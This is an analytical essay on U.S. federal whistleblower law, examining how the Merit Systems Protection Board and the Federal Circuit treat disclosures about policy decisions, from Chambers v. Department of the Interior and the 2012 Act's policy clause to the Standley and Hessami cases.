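When the case went back to the Board, it had only two members. They agreed in 2009 that the firing should stand, but disagreed about why. Neil McPhie thought that the law protected some of Chambers's statements, but that the department would have fired her anyway. Mary Rose thought that the law protected none of them. Chambers appealed again.

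In *Chambers v. DOI*, Judge Dyk (2010) began with cases that employees had won. In each, he found specific allegations or evidence of harm that had already happened or of detailed circumstances that made harm likely soon. A sandblaster had coughed up blood, and a man who worked around dismantled missiles blamed their toxic residue for his sinus infections.

Julie Johnston worked for the office that trains armed staff to protect and transport nuclear weapons. Courthouse News reported that in January 2006 her supervisors planned to take safety duties away from trained managers and give them to other employees, who she said lacked the right education and experience. They reprimanded her for repeatedly objecting. Although her complaint concerned a proposed policy and harm that had not yet happened, the Federal Circuit ruled in 2008 that the Board must hear her case, because she had described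 the rigours and risks of the training in detail. The court decided only that she had alleged enough, and she still had to prove her allegations.

Johnston and Braga show how an employee can make a warning about the future specific. Braga compared the threat in the field with the threat the armour was designed to withstand, and anyone who knew both could see why a soldier might die. Johnston named the duties, the people who would take them over and the skills those people lacked. Herman, by contrast, described an arrangement that was working and imagined that somebody might make a mistake.

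Chambers's remark about the Baltimore-Washington Parkway was easier to judge than either of those cases. Dyk held that the law protected it because she named a serious consequence, more traffic accidents, and its cause, the reduction from four officers to two. The harm was certain because it had already occurred.

The Post reported 706 accidents on the parkway from January to October, more than in any full year of the previous four. Traffic or weather could have contributed, so the figure does not prove that the shortage of officers caused the accidents. But Chambers needed only a reasonable belief and did not have to exclude every other explanation. The court found her belief reasonable because of her expertise and Murphy's admission that changes in police staffing could affect traffic safety.

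The court did not protect Chambers's remark that she had asked for $8 million more. Her lawyers conceded that the remark by itself revealed no danger, but argued that it was part of a larger disclosure about the danger of having too little money for enough officers. The court accepted that budgets limit how much protection the police can provide, but it did not agree that the danger from having too few officers made the budget remark protected. Knowing that a police chief wants $8 million more doesn't tell a reader who is at risk or from what.

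The court did not decide whether the law protected her other remarks. Charge 2 rested on a single written description of misconduct, which included the parkway remark and others about unprotected green spaces and unarmed guards. Under an established rule, the Board may not split such a charge and sustain only part of it, so the whole charge failed. The Board then had to decide whether the department would have fired Chambers without it.

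### Reinstatement in 2011

In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011), the Merit Systems Protection Board ruled on the statements that the court had left undecided.

| What Chambers said | Protected? | The Board's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drug dealers were returning to small parks | Yes | The harm had already occurred |
| There were too few officers to protect "green spaces" | Yes | It summed up the more detailed claim about drug dealing |
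| Officers were working 12-hour shifts with few breaks | No | She gave no example of harm from fatigue |
| Her "greatest fear" was a death in a park or a missed threat at a monument | No | It was vague, and no facts supported it |
| Officers on another parkway had to "turn our backs on drunk drivers" | Yes | A specific danger already existed |
| The staffing crisis would "almost surely" cost a life or a monument | No | It was too speculative |

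A general statement can therefore be protected if a detailed one on the same subject accompanies it. The remark about green spaces might not have been protected on its own, but the report of drug dealing added the detail it lacked.

The Board was also flexible about what counts as harm that has already occurred. Chambers did not identify a crash caused by a drunk driver whom her officers had let go, but the police had already stopped making certain arrests, which exposed other people to a risk. Exhausted officers guarding a monument arguably expose people to a risk too. The difference may be that everyone knows how drunk drivers kill people, while a tired guard matters most if an attacker comes. The Board accepted that staffing could fall so low that a prediction of likely harm would be reasonable, but it found nothing in Chambers's statements to show that she reasonably believed it had fallen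 that far.

The Board then considered whether the department would have acted anyway, and found the department's case weak. Charges 5 and 6 concerned events between June and September 2003, but nobody had started to discipline Chambers for them until the article appeared. That same day, Murphy had a personnel officer stay until eight in the evening to draft a disciplinary document. He later could not clearly remember giving one of the instructions that Chambers had supposedly ignored. The official who fired her had testified that charges 2, 3 and 5 together justified firing her, but the court had since thrown out charge 2.

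By January 2011, six and a half years after she was fired, Chambers had proved that her warnings were more than a policy disagreement. The Board held that month that the department had not shown by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken any action against her without her disclosures. It ordered the department to cancel the firing, restore her to her job with effect from July 2004, and pay her lost wages with interest.

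Rose, who had earlier found none of the statements protected, agreed with the result but called the case an anomaly. The head of a police force normally carries out the policies of political superiors, who can dismiss her at will. Chambers had publicly opposed her superiors' policies, yet she had the same job protection as an ordinary civil servant because nobody had classified her post as policy-making. An official in one of the new Schedule Policy/Career posts who gave the same interview could not take the case to the Board as Chambers did.

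### Can any policy complaint become a danger?

*Chambers* may allow an employee who would lose under *White* to avoid the non-debatable standard by describing the same complaint as a report of danger. Not every employee could do this, because many complaints have nothing to do with health or safety. White, for example, could not have claimed that the Air Force's rules on college libraries would injure anyone.

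The three factors exclude many statements about safety, including three of the six in the table. The court's treatment of the $8 million remark shows that a budget request is not protected merely because an employee connects it to public safety. But the Board does not have to discuss the factors explicitly. In *Auston v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2010), the Federal Circuit accepted a ruling that did not mention them, because the Board had applied the statutory words "substantial and specific". The outcome therefore depends heavily on how a particular judge reads those words.

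The food inspector from the earlier example could also use this category. If he writes only that fewer inspections will make food less safe, his disclosure resembles that of the environmental employee in the Senate's example. Suppose instead that he names three plants where monthly visits found contamination last year, and explains that under the new schedule the food would reach shops before an inspector returned. He has then said who is at risk, how, and roughly when, and he no longer has to prove that his superior's decision was indefensible.

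He has recast a policy complaint as a danger, but to do so he had to supply the facts that the public and Congress would want. Employees with an agenda can do the same. Chambers was plainly campaigning for a larger budget, and the parkway accidents were part of her argument for it. As Sapin had pointed out, her motive made no difference, because protection depends on what an employee discloses.

A disclosure can meet the danger test even if the policy does more good than harm. If moving officers to the monuments prevented a massacre and caused a few more crashes, a report about the crashes could still be a protected disclosure. This burdens managers, who may have to keep a subordinate who openly criticises the plan she is supposed to carry out. The Air Force avoided that burden in *White*. But the public also hears about the harm done by policies whose benefits officials are usually happy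 to announce.

The factors work less well for rare disasters. Chambers was protected for reporting traffic accidents and drug dealing, but not for her gravest warning, that people might die or a monument might be lost. Evidence of a rare disaster often appears only after it has happened, so a test that gives more weight to past harm will miss some of the most important warnings. Under *Johnston*, an employee may still be protected if they can explain in detail how the disaster would happen. Chambers's email predicted a disaster but did not explain why the force had become too small to prevent it.

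Later events may also support a warning without helping the person who gave it. In its statement on the 2008 ruling, PEER, the group that represented Chambers, cited a report from that same month by the department's inspector general, which found that the Park Police still had too few officers and too little money. The Board nonetheless ruled in 2011 that her prediction was too speculative. It judged the prediction by what she had told Weatherly in December 2003, and her email had given no facts that anyone could use to test it.

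## The 2012 Act and its exclusion of policy decisions

By 2011 judges had decided that the WPA can protect an employee who criticises a lawful policy. Under *White* the policy must have been wrong beyond debate, while under *Chambers* it is enough that the policy creates a substantial and specific danger. The list of protected disclosures still did not mention policy. Congress addressed policy in the 2012 Act by defining "disclosure", and the definition appears to set a new limit on what employees may safely say.

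### The policy clause in three parts

The policy clause is section 2302(a)(2)(D) of title 5 of the U.S. Code. Congress enacted the wording that the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs had sent to the Senate floor.

The Act's definition of a disclosure begins broadly, with a "formal or informal communication or transmission". This covers both a letter to an inspector general and a remark in a corridor. Congress also overruled three Federal Circuit decisions that had read the word narrowly. The court had denied protection to employees who complained to the wrongdoer (*Horton v. Department of the Navy*), revealed something already known (*Meuwissen v. Department of Interior*), or reported problems as part of their normal duties (*Willis v. Department of Agriculture*). None of these facts now defeats a claim, nor does the employee's motive or a long delay in reporting.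 Congress kept one extra requirement, that employees whose main job is to find and report wrongdoing, such as auditors, must also prove that the agency acted in reprisal.

The definition then excludes any "communication concerning policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretionary authority". The exclusion applies only if the decision is lawful and officials had a choice about it. Congress did not define "policy decisions", so the phrase could cover a nationwide programme like the Air Force's college standards or a supervisor's choice of who works on Fridays. The word "concerning" widens the exclusion to almost anything an employee might say about such a decision.

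The last part, which begins with "unless", restores protection if the employee reasonably believes that the disclosure is evidence of wrongdoing or danger in any of the five categories in the list of protected disclosures.

### Does the exclusion remove anything?

Read literally, the exclusion of policy decisions does not change who is protected. Suppose the food inspector's letter about the cut in inspections concerns a lawful policy decision. If he reasonably believes that the cut is gross mismanagement, the exception that begins with "unless" applies, so his letter is a disclosure, and the same belief brings it within the list of protected subjects. If he has no such reasonable belief, the exclusion covers his letter, but he would have lost without it, because the list protects only employees who reasonably believe they are reporting one of its subjects.

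The definition of "disclosure" excludes a communication about a lawful discretionary policy decision unless the employee reasonably believes it reveals one of the five kinds of wrongdoing. The list of protected disclosures already requires that belief for every communication, so the exclusion makes no difference to which communications are protected.

Judges usually presume that every clause in a statute has some effect, so they may give new meaning to a clause that would otherwise change no outcome. They can avoid this by reading the clause as a restatement of existing law that Congress added to reassure managers. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs described it this way, as "consistent with Federal Circuit precedent" and with what Congress had intended since 1978. The Board had held something similar before 2012. In the passage that Prost quoted in *Chambers*,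 it wrote that a policy disagreement could be the basis for a protected disclosure only if the policy was wrong beyond debate.

The committee's authorities for this are rather weak. It cited a 1999 decision, *Gilbert v. Department of Commerce*, instead of *White*, which had dealt with the question at length. It also relied on the 1978 example of the environmental employee, which concerned dangers to the public rather than policy in general.

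Under the other reading, the clause is a threshold test. Because the exclusion is part of the definition of "disclosure", a judge can apply it before considering the list of protected subjects. The order makes no logical difference, but it may well matter in practice when a judge is deciding from the papers whether to hold a hearing. Once the judge has called a complaint a policy matter, the employee's facts can start to look like mere support for an opinion.

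An administrative judge seems to have reasoned this way in the case the Federal Circuit later decided as *Standley v. Merit Sys. Prot. Bd.* (2017). The judge dismissed the claim for lack of jurisdiction, finding that the disclosures concerned "a policy decision" and so were not protected.

The usual formula, as stated in a Federal Circuit opinion published by FindLaw, is that a communication about a lawful policy decision has no protection unless the employee reasonably believes that it "separately" qualifies under one of the listed categories. This is correct if it means only that the employee must satisfy one of the five categories. But a judge could mistakenly read it to mean that the employee must find some wrongdoing apart from the policy. Under *White* the policy itself can be gross mismanagement, and in *Chambers* the danger came directly from the decision to move officers to the monuments.

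The Senate report also counts against reading the clause as a screen. When judges weeded out weak claims, the committee wanted them to ask whether the employee's belief was reasonable, "rather than whether the employee's disclosure of information meets the statutory definition". It warned the Board and the courts not to create new exceptions in place of those the bill overturned. The clause is therefore better read as a restatement, even if a judge may be tempted to use it as a screen.

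### A request from senior executives

The clause goes back to a 2003 hearing on an earlier version of the bill. The Senior Executives Association, which represents top career civil servants, argued that a law protecting disclosures on any subject might cover employees who merely disagreed with their managers' lawful policy decisions. It asked the senators to deny protection to disclosures relating to policy disagreements.

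The association's members had an obvious interest, since they were the managers whom such employees would be criticising, but their concern was also reasonable. The bill was meant to stop judges from narrowing the word "any" in "any disclosure", and a judge who applied that instruction strictly might have protected ordinary dissent. The Federal Circuit had not yet decided White's second appeal, so no one could cite its ruling as a safeguard.

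The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs gave the association only part of what it wanted. The committee wanted to leave "general philosophical or policy disagreements" unprotected but still protect employees who reveal substantial misconduct, "even if the misconduct flows from a policy decision". The word "unless" preserves that protection. According to the committee, evidence of any of the five kinds of wrongdoing stays protected whether or not it relates to a policy, and however well or badly officials carried out that policy.

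The version of the bill in the Congressional Record shows that the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs struck some words from the policy exclusion's exception for violations of law. The words would have required a violation to occur "during the conscientious carrying out of official duties". Read literally, they would have let an employee who criticised a policy rely on an official's honest mistake but not on a deliberate crime. They were probably left over from a provision in a previous bill that excluded minor, inadvertent violations. The committee had dropped that provision because employees might keep quiet for fear that a judge would find their disclosure too minor.

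### A reasonable belief is enough

The 2012 Act also put the disinterested observer test from *Lachance* into the statute, without the demand for irrefragable proof. The codified test applies "[f]or purposes of paragraph (8)", which lists the protected disclosures. The policy clause is in a different subsection and uses the words "reasonably believes" without defining them, so an agency might argue that some other test applies there. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs answered this argument in its report, stating that an employee is protected if they reasonably believe that the information reveals listed misconduct and not just a policy disagreement.

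This matters most to employees who are wrong about the law. Suppose the food inspector reasonably reads a regulation as requiring monthly visits, and a court later decides that two a year are enough. His superior's decision was a lawful exercise of discretion, so the exclusion covers his letter. But because he reasonably believed that she was breaking a rule, the "unless" clause restores his protection, even though he misread the regulation.

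### Footnote 37

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs was less clear about what an employee must reasonably believe when alleging gross mismanagement. In footnote 37 of Senate Report 112-155, the committee wrote that the wording of the non-debatable standard in *White* "could cause confusion". A judge could read that wording to require proof that the misconduct actually occurred, when the employee needs only a reasonable belief that it did.

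This criticism does not address the main difficulty with *White*. Even if judges apply the reasonable belief test correctly, the employee must still reasonably believe that the policy was wrong beyond debate, which is hard when qualified people openly defend it.

However, the committee also wrote that the appropriate standard for gross mismanagement was the one it had approved earlier in its report, the definition the Board used in *Swanson v. General Services Administration* (2008). This is the Board's usual definition, which is based on a substantial risk to the agency's mission and does not mention debate.

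The footnote's cross-reference directs readers to the committee's section on reasonable belief, but the committee's approval of *Swanson* comes just before that section. An agency's lawyer could therefore argue that the footnote was only a reminder about reasonable belief. The more natural reading is that the committee preferred *Swanson*'s definition of gross mismanagement, since it is the only one the committee called appropriate.

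The facts of *Swanson* suggest how much the choice could matter. According to *Hearing Ordered in Whistleblowing Case*, by the law firm Gilbert Employment Law, Swanson worked in a small business office of the General Services Administration in Fort Worth. He reported that the acting regional administrator had cut all but two of the office's positions for the entire region, and alleged that he was then given menial tasks. An administrative judge dismissed his appeal without the hearing she had first scheduled. The Board disagreed and held that a reasonable person could see gross mismanagement in staff cuts drastic enough to undermine the office's mission.

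Deciding how many people should work in an office is a typical policy decision, and the cuts could be defended, for example, as a way to save money. According to Gilbert Employment Law, the Board considered how the cuts would affect the mission, not whether anyone could defend them. But the case was at an early stage, so the Board had to accept Swanson's allegations as true, and he still had to prove them. The firm also noted that few Board decisions had found reprisal for disclosing gross mismanagement or abuse of authority.

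Congress did not put the *Swanson* definition into the Act, although it could correct the Federal Circuit when it wanted to, as it did by rewriting the statute to overrule *Horton*, *Meuwissen* and *Willis* and to eliminate the requirement of irrefragable proof. A committee's footnote may persuade a court but does not bind it, and *White* remained precedent after the Act passed.

### One inspection cut under both definitions

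The two definitions often give the same answer. To see where they differ, suppose the food agency's monthly visits found 60 cases of contamination last year. Each case lasts about a month before routine cleaning removes it, so two visits a year would catch roughly one case in six, or about 10 instead of 60.

The superior knows this. She wants the inspectors to work through a backlog of export certificates that is costing farmers sales, and she thinks the plants' own tests will catch most of the contamination. She consults a panel of food scientists, who split evenly. The inspector knows about the split when he writes his letter.

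Under *Swanson* he has a strong case. The agency exists to catch contamination, and he can show that it will miss most of what it used to find. Under *White* he probably loses, because half the panel supports the plan and he has no reason to think those scientists unreasonable. Changing the facts changes the answers:

| Facts | *Swanson* definition | *White* standard |
|---|---|---|
| The scientists are split, as above | Protected | Not protected |
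| Two years later, illness has risen sharply and none of the scientists still defends the cut | Protected | Protected |
| The superior misread 60 cases as 6, and nobody defends the cut once the mistake comes out | Protected | Protected |
| The scientists' support is secret, and everything the inspector could learn condemns the cut | Protected | Protected |
| The cut affects only warehouses of sealed cans, where inspectors have never found anything | Not protected | Not protected |

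The definitions give different results when a decision puts the mission at serious risk but reasonable people can still defend it. These are often the decisions that matter most, because officials rarely take a large risk without some argument for it. White, for example, lost his case even though an administrative judge had found a substantial risk to the mission.

Some policy judgments remain under *Swanson*. If the superior had moved the inspectors to imported food, where each visit finds twice as many cases, the agency might catch more contamination overall. The inspector would have to explain why the agency's ability to do its job had suffered, which would reopen much of the argument about priorities. The Board's first *Chambers* decision shows how an agency can use this need for policy judgment in its defense, by insisting that its leaders decide what the mission is.

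A separate provision of the 2012 Act could help him if his superior hid the figures. It protects employees who disclose efforts to "distort, misrepresent, or suppress research, analysis, or technical information", if they reasonably believe that the censorship is causing or will cause wrongdoing or danger in one of the five categories. If the superior deleted the estimate of 10 cases from a briefing for Congress, the employee could report the deletion without having to show that the cut itself was indefensible.

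### What the Board and the Federal Circuit did next

The Board has continued to ask whether a decision was debatable despite footnote 37. In *Webb v. Department of the Interior* (2015), it held that a policy disagreement must still qualify separately under one of the five categories. A footnote in that decision also excluded merely debatable management decisions from gross mismanagement, and the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Initial Decision* (2022) cites the *Webb* footnote alongside the policy clause.

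"More than merely debatable" is an older and looser phrase than "not debatable among reasonable people". A decision could be called more than debatable when the case against it is very strong, even if a few sensible people support it. In practice, the phrases are close enough that a judge can switch between them without noticing.

The Merit Systems Protection Board applied the *Swanson* definition on its own in *Salazar v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2022). Anthony Salazar supervised drivers for the department's health care system in Los Angeles. In October 2013 he warned his superiors that the keys and fuel cards for 88 vehicles, used in an outreach programme for homeless veterans, were in a room that almost anyone could enter. Staff could not account for 30 of the vehicles, and he knew of ten fuel cards that were suspected of being used fraudulently.

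An internal investigation found that Salazar's supervisor had failed to oversee the fleet properly. The supervisor received a letter of counselling and held Salazar partly responsible for it. He delayed Salazar's training, gave him new performance standards, and eventually proposed firing him for failing to meet them. The department fired Salazar in February 2015.

The Board held that Salazar could reasonably believe the loss of control over the vehicles threatened the department's ability to serve veterans. It quoted *Swanson* and did not apply the non-debatable standard. It then sent the case back for a judge to decide whether the department would have acted the same way without his emails.

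That is encouraging for employees, but *Salazar* does not show that the Board has abandoned *White*. The vehicle losses were not a policy decision, the supervisor agreed that "something was amiss", and the department had not disputed that the law protected the emails. *White* concerned lawful policies, so the Board could rely on *Swanson* without contradicting it. A case like Swanson's own, in which an official deliberately cuts staff and gives a respectable reason, would test whether the Board still follows *White*.

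The Federal Circuit has moved the other way. R. Scott Stevens, a computer specialist at the Federal Aviation Administration, complained that managers had placed about 700 technology employees in new positions without open competition during a reorganisation. In *Stevens v. Merit System Protection Board* (2017), the court quoted the Board's definition of gross mismanagement and then added the non-debatable standard, as though an employee had to meet both. It did not mention the policy clause or footnote 37.

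The judges in *Stevens* also left out an important qualification. The court in *White* had imposed its standard on claims that "a lawful agency policy" amounts to gross mismanagement, but the *Stevens* judges wrote only that "[f]or gross mismanagement" the employee must disclose errors beyond debate. If later courts follow that wording, the strict standard would also apply to blunders that are not policies, like the missing vehicles in *Salazar*.

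The decision is weak support for so large a change. The court did not publish it as a precedent, and Stevens would probably have lost under *Swanson* too. He conceded that his pleadings might look vague, and the agency had authority to reassign people without competition. The Board counted his experience against him, reasoning that a supervisor with 32 years in technical leadership would know that such reassignments are not suspicious in themselves. The judges agreed that he had expressed "at most, a disagreement", and he had not explained how the reassignments would harm the agency's mission.

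More recent cases have done little to settle the choice. In *Yomi v. MSPB* (2025), the Federal Circuit said an administrative judge had rejected a claim that supervisors' statements could be gross mismanagement. In June 2026 the Federal Circuit (2026) described a complaint by an employee named Gomez that managers had refused to convert a post to a different personnel system, a change that would have helped him compete for it. He got a hearing, but the administrative judge denied him relief.

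That same month, the Federal Circuit listed the five categories in *Sanicola v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2026) without quoting either definition of gross mismanagement. It did not need to, because an administrative judge had found that the law protected Kathyo Sanicola's reports that colleagues swore at work and that a refrigerator was kept where storage regulations did not allow it. She lost because the department proved that it would have fired her anyway for repeatedly speeding in a government vehicle.

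The Merit Systems Protection Board has also had less opportunity to clarify its position. According to its *MSPB APR for FY 2025*, it had only one member from April 10, 2025, and so lacked a quorum for about half of fiscal year 2025. Administrative judges continued to issue initial decisions, but the Board could not rule on which definition they should use for a deliberate policy.

### Other appeals courts

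Congress could also reduce the Federal Circuit's control over this area of law by letting other courts hear the cases. At the 2003 hearing, Stephen Kohn of the National Whistleblower Center pointed out that when one court hears every appeal, no other court can disagree with it. The Supreme Court takes cases mainly to resolve disagreements between appeals courts, so a mistake by the Federal Circuit could last indefinitely.

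The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs found this persuasive, and noted that several courts of appeals already heard whistleblower cases under laws on fraud, banking, nuclear energy and aviation. It proposed allowing the wider choice of courts for a five-year trial period. Congress allowed it for two years at first and made it permanent in 2018.

The change has not yet produced a well-known alternative to *White* on gross mismanagement. Its clearest effect so far has been on a different rule, which places an extra burden on employees who make disclosures in the normal course of their duties. When a Forest Service purchasing agent named Acha took her case to the Tenth Circuit, the Office of Special Counsel filed a brief arguing that this burden should apply only to people whose core job is investigating wrongdoing. It then asked Congress to write that limit into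 law, and Congress did so in December 2017. Salazar benefited from the limit five years later, because the administrative judge had wrongly imposed the burden on him.

In a footnote to *Salazar*, the Merit Systems Protection Board explained that the Federal Circuit's precedents had historically bound it on such questions, but that it must now consider that an employee may appeal to any appropriate court. A different rule could plausibly start in the Ninth Circuit, which did not require an error beyond debate in *Coons*. But Coons reported a suspicious refund, so a real conflict with *White* would require a case about a policy that endangers an agency's mission and that reasonable people still defend.

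## Two technical disputes since 2012: a satellite engineer and a hospital pharmacist

Vaughn Standley, an engineer at the Department of Energy, lost a whistleblower case in 2017 without a hearing. The Board also dismissed the case of Negar Hessami, a hospital pharmacist, without a hearing, but the Federal Circuit revived it in 2020. Standley and Hessami were both experts who thought other qualified people were making a bad technical decision, and the Board called each dispute a debatable question of policy.

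### A payload to detect nuclear explosions

Standley worked for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. His office supplied sensors for Air Force satellites to detect nuclear explosions. In January 2014 he told his superiors that they needed to field SABRS3, the third version of one set of these sensors. In July he approved plans to begin fitting it to an Air Force satellite.

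Rhys Williams, a senior official above him, objected by email on August 8. Williams, who was deciding whether to stop the funding, wrote that their agency should supply only the sensors, that the arrangement for carrying them was a "kluge", and that he did not want to pay for it for the next 20 years. Standley agreed that it was a "total kluge" but felt equipped to deal with it, and wrote, "We will stop when you decide."

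A month later the department advertised for a director of Standley's office. He applied, but the department cancelled the vacancy, advertised it again in 2015 and chose one of his colleagues. Standley alleged that this was retaliation for saying that SABRS3 was needed and for refusing to go along with a plan to cancel it.

Standley relied on section 1065 of the National Defense Authorization Act of 2008, which requires the Secretary of Defense to keep the country's ability to detect nuclear explosions from space at or above its level when the Act passed. This was a sensible choice because, under footnote 2 of *White*, the non-debatable standard does not apply to alleged violations of law. He needed only a reasonable belief that dropping SABRS3 would break section 1065. He also claimed to have disclosed a substantial and specific danger to the public, though not gross mismanagement, and he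 invoked a separate provision that protects employees who refuse an order to break the law.

### The 2017 ruling on section 1065

An administrative judge dismissed Standley's appeal without a hearing. The Merit Systems Protection Board upheld the dismissal in *Standley v. Department of Energy* (2017), and three Federal Circuit judges affirmed it that November in *Standley v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2017).

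The judges found nothing in section 1065 that Williams could have violated. Congress gave the duty to the Secretary of Defense, and the Department of Energy only helps him carry it out. Congress also set a level of capability without prescribing any device, so nobody breaks the law until the capability falls below that level. An interagency committee has discretion over how to maintain it. Williams had at most recommended that this committee stop funding SABRS3, and Standley conceded that senior people in the Air Force and at Strategic Command also opposed the payload. The judges concluded that no neutral observer could think it illegal to recommend a lawful option to the committee that had to choose.

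This is the natural reading of section 1065. But an employee who misreads a law is still protected if the mistake is reasonable, and Standley's department had encouraged his mistake. In its budget request for 2013, the department asked Congress for more money to build sensors for the monitoring, which it said section 1065 required. In 2017, the Federal Circuit did not discuss the budget requests. They became central only in Standley's later case, when he could no longer use them to show that his belief had been reasonable.

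Standley's claim of danger failed for lack of detail. The Merit Systems Protection Board accepted that a delayed response to a nuclear explosion in space would endanger the public, but found that he had not shown such an explosion was more than a possibility at some undefined time. It contrasted his case with Johnston's, in which the training had already led to a series of accidents. Standley had given no figures for the harm or its likelihood, and he did not challenge these findings when he went to court.

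Standley had told the Board that he could not reveal some of his supporting information because it was classified. The Board answered that the officials who debated SABRS3 would have taken that information into account. This is a weak answer. Since *Chambers*, a danger still counts as one even if the people in charge have considered and accepted it. But an engineer on a classified programme may be unable to give a judge the details needed to show that the danger is specific.

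Standley's claim about refusing an illegal order was even weaker. Williams had not ordered him to stop, and Standley had offered to stop whenever Williams made up his mind. The Board found no sign that anyone had punished Standley for refusing.

### What the policy label contributed

Like the administrative judge, the Federal Circuit called SABRS3 a matter of policy, writing that Standley's allegations "amount to a policy dispute" and that the policy clause excluded decisions about the programme. It then asked whether he could still have reasonably believed that he was reporting a violation of law or a danger to the public, and answered no to both. That is the right way to apply the clause. Standley lost because his disclosure fit neither category, and the judges could have reached the same result without mentioning policy.

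The Board was less careful, adding that employees who dispute "fairly debatable policy decisions" are not protected and citing *O'Donnell v. Department of Agriculture*, a case about gross mismanagement. Standley's lawyer objected that Standley had not alleged gross mismanagement, and that the Senate committee had criticised the *White* standard on which *O'Donnell* relied. The Board replied that it had already settled the meaning of the committee's footnote in *Webb*, and that Standley's belief in a danger was unreasonable in any case.

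The lawyer was right about the categories. Prost had held in *Chambers* that debate over a policy does not determine whether the policy creates a danger. She was one of the three judges who heard Standley's appeal. Their opinion cites *O'Donnell*, but they assessed the danger using the factors from *Chambers*.

### One letter, two results

Williams did not cancel SABRS3. The Board's later decision, reproduced in an appendix to *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Standley, 2022), describes what happened next. The interagency committee met in April 2015, and Standley reported afterwards that there would be no gaps in coverage. Williams credited him with this and wrote that the agency "must do" SABRS3. But that summer Williams agreed to a Defense Department request to suspend meetings of the board that oversaw the detection system, and in September he told Standley to stop paying for work on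 ground equipment.

On September 23 Standley wrote to Rose Gottemoeller, an under secretary of state, and accused Williams of obstructing section 1065. He sent copies to several people, including the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, and to the Office of Special Counsel. In November Standley's new supervisor wrote in his annual evaluation that the way he had made the disclosure "may have been counterproductive", and gave him a lower rating.

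The Federal Circuit ruled on this letter the same day in November 2017, in a second opinion also called *Standley v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2017). In a footnote, the court treated the letter's contents as a policy dispute for the reasons given in the first opinion. This was too quick, because Standley had also complained in the letter that the Defense Department was abandoning its responsibility for the ground equipment. Section 1065 binds the Secretary of Defense, so pointing out that the law does not bind the Department of Energy does not answer that complaint. Standley might well have lost anyway, since he was predicting that the capability would fall, and the law is not broken until it does.

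Standley also argued that the law protected him for sending a copy of the letter to the Special Counsel, whatever the letter said. The Federal Circuit did not decide this question. An employee must first raise the precise ground of a complaint with the Special Counsel, and Standley had never told that office that he was being punished for writing to it. The judges left him free to file again.

He did so and won. In November 2018 an administrative judge found that the department had lowered his ratings for 2015 and 2016 because he had included the Special Counsel among the letter's recipients, and ordered it to reconstruct the ratings. She wrote that Williams had produced documents "so indicative of retaliatory animus" that later explanations could not overcome them. The letter had failed as a disclosure of wrongdoing, but a separate paragraph of the statute protects employees who lawfully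 give information to the Special Counsel, and the judge could apply it without deciding whether SABRS3 was a matter of policy.

### The 2022 decision

Standley went back to the Board in 2020 over three director's posts he had failed to get in 2014, 2015 and 2017. Judges had already held that his disclosures were unprotected, so he argued that his superiors had believed they were protected. The Board also protects people whom officials wrongly take to be whistleblowers, and in those cases it considers what the officials believed. Standley said that Williams and another manager, Edward Watkins, thought section 1065 bound the department and so saw him as reporting a violation of it.

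This claim got past the first stage. Standley did not ask for a hearing, and in June 2021 an administrative judge decided on the written evidence that he had not proved it. Judge Plager affirmed that decision in *Standley v. Department of Energy* (2022). Standley's best evidence was the department's budget requests, which cited section 1065 year after year, and a 2015 email in which Williams wrote that the agency had increased funding "to meet US law". But Williams had written in 2014 that "[w]e hold no requirements", and both managers had treated gaps in coverage as a problem for several agencies. Plager acknowledged that someone else weighing the email and the budget requests might have sided with Standley. However, the court had to uphold the finding if substantial evidence supported it, and Plager concluded that the evidence met that standard.

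Standley asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and made one good point about the budget requests. The administrative judge had written that citing a law to support a budget item does not mean that the law requires the programme. This was a statement about the law, but the case depended on what officials believed, and Plager restated it as a finding about belief. Correcting this error might not have won Standley the case, because he had to prove what the two men thought, and Williams's own words were evidence against him.

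Plager used the policy label only in his closing summary, where he described Standley as trying to turn a policy decision he disagreed with into apparent wrongdoing. The decision itself rested on proof of what managers believed. Fed Circuit Blog lists the 2022 opinion as precedential, unlike the two from 2017, so its ruling on that proof binds later judges. Someone who cites the opinion as authority on policy disagreements is relying on a passing remark.

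None of the three opinions contains a holding on gross mismanagement. If Standley had claimed it, the result would have depended on which definition applied, which the 2012 Act left open. He might have had a case under the *Swanson* definition, since a gap in coverage plainly makes an office that exists to detect nuclear explosions worse at its job. Under *White* he would almost certainly have lost, because senior military people opposed the payload and he had himself agreed that the plan for carrying it was a mess and that Williams should decide how much of that to tolerate.

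### Hepatitis C drugs in West Virginia

Hessami was chief of pharmacy at the Veterans Affairs (VA) medical center in Martinsburg, West Virginia, when the first drugs that could cure hepatitis C, simeprevir and sofosbuvir, came on the market in 2013. Judge Reyna (2020) set out her account in *Hessami v. MSPB*. The drugs cost hundreds of dollars a pill, and doctors often prescribed them together, typically for 12 weeks. In the autumn of 2014, two much cheaper treatments, Viekira and Harvoni, became available, and the VA's regional network recommended them for all new patients from January 2015.

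One doctor at the center, Trent Nichols, continued to start patients on the older pair and kept some on it for longer than 12 weeks. Hessami said Nichols had never prescribed hepatitis C drugs before he came to the center in about September 2014. She asked him in meetings to justify exceeding the guidelines, and told senior staff that he was overspending and exposing patients to needless side effects.

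In an email on February 17, 2015, she wrote that the older pair cost about $52,000 per patient per month, compared with about $14,000 for Harvoni and $8,000 for Viekira. Nichols had started four patients on the older drugs that month, which cost almost $208,000, and the regional network would not reimburse the center. By her prices, Harvoni would have cost $56,000 for the same four patients. In other emails and meetings, she warned that the center had spent $9 million of its $13 million annual budget for these drugs by January. The chief of staff told her not to mention the $9 million publicly again.

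The chief of medicine, Deborah Bennett, responded to the email by blocking new prescriptions for the older pair unless staff discussed the need with her. Late in 2015 a pharmacy employee accused Hessami of misconduct. The VA suspended Hessami and later demoted her for conduct unbecoming a supervisor, which she said was a reprisal.

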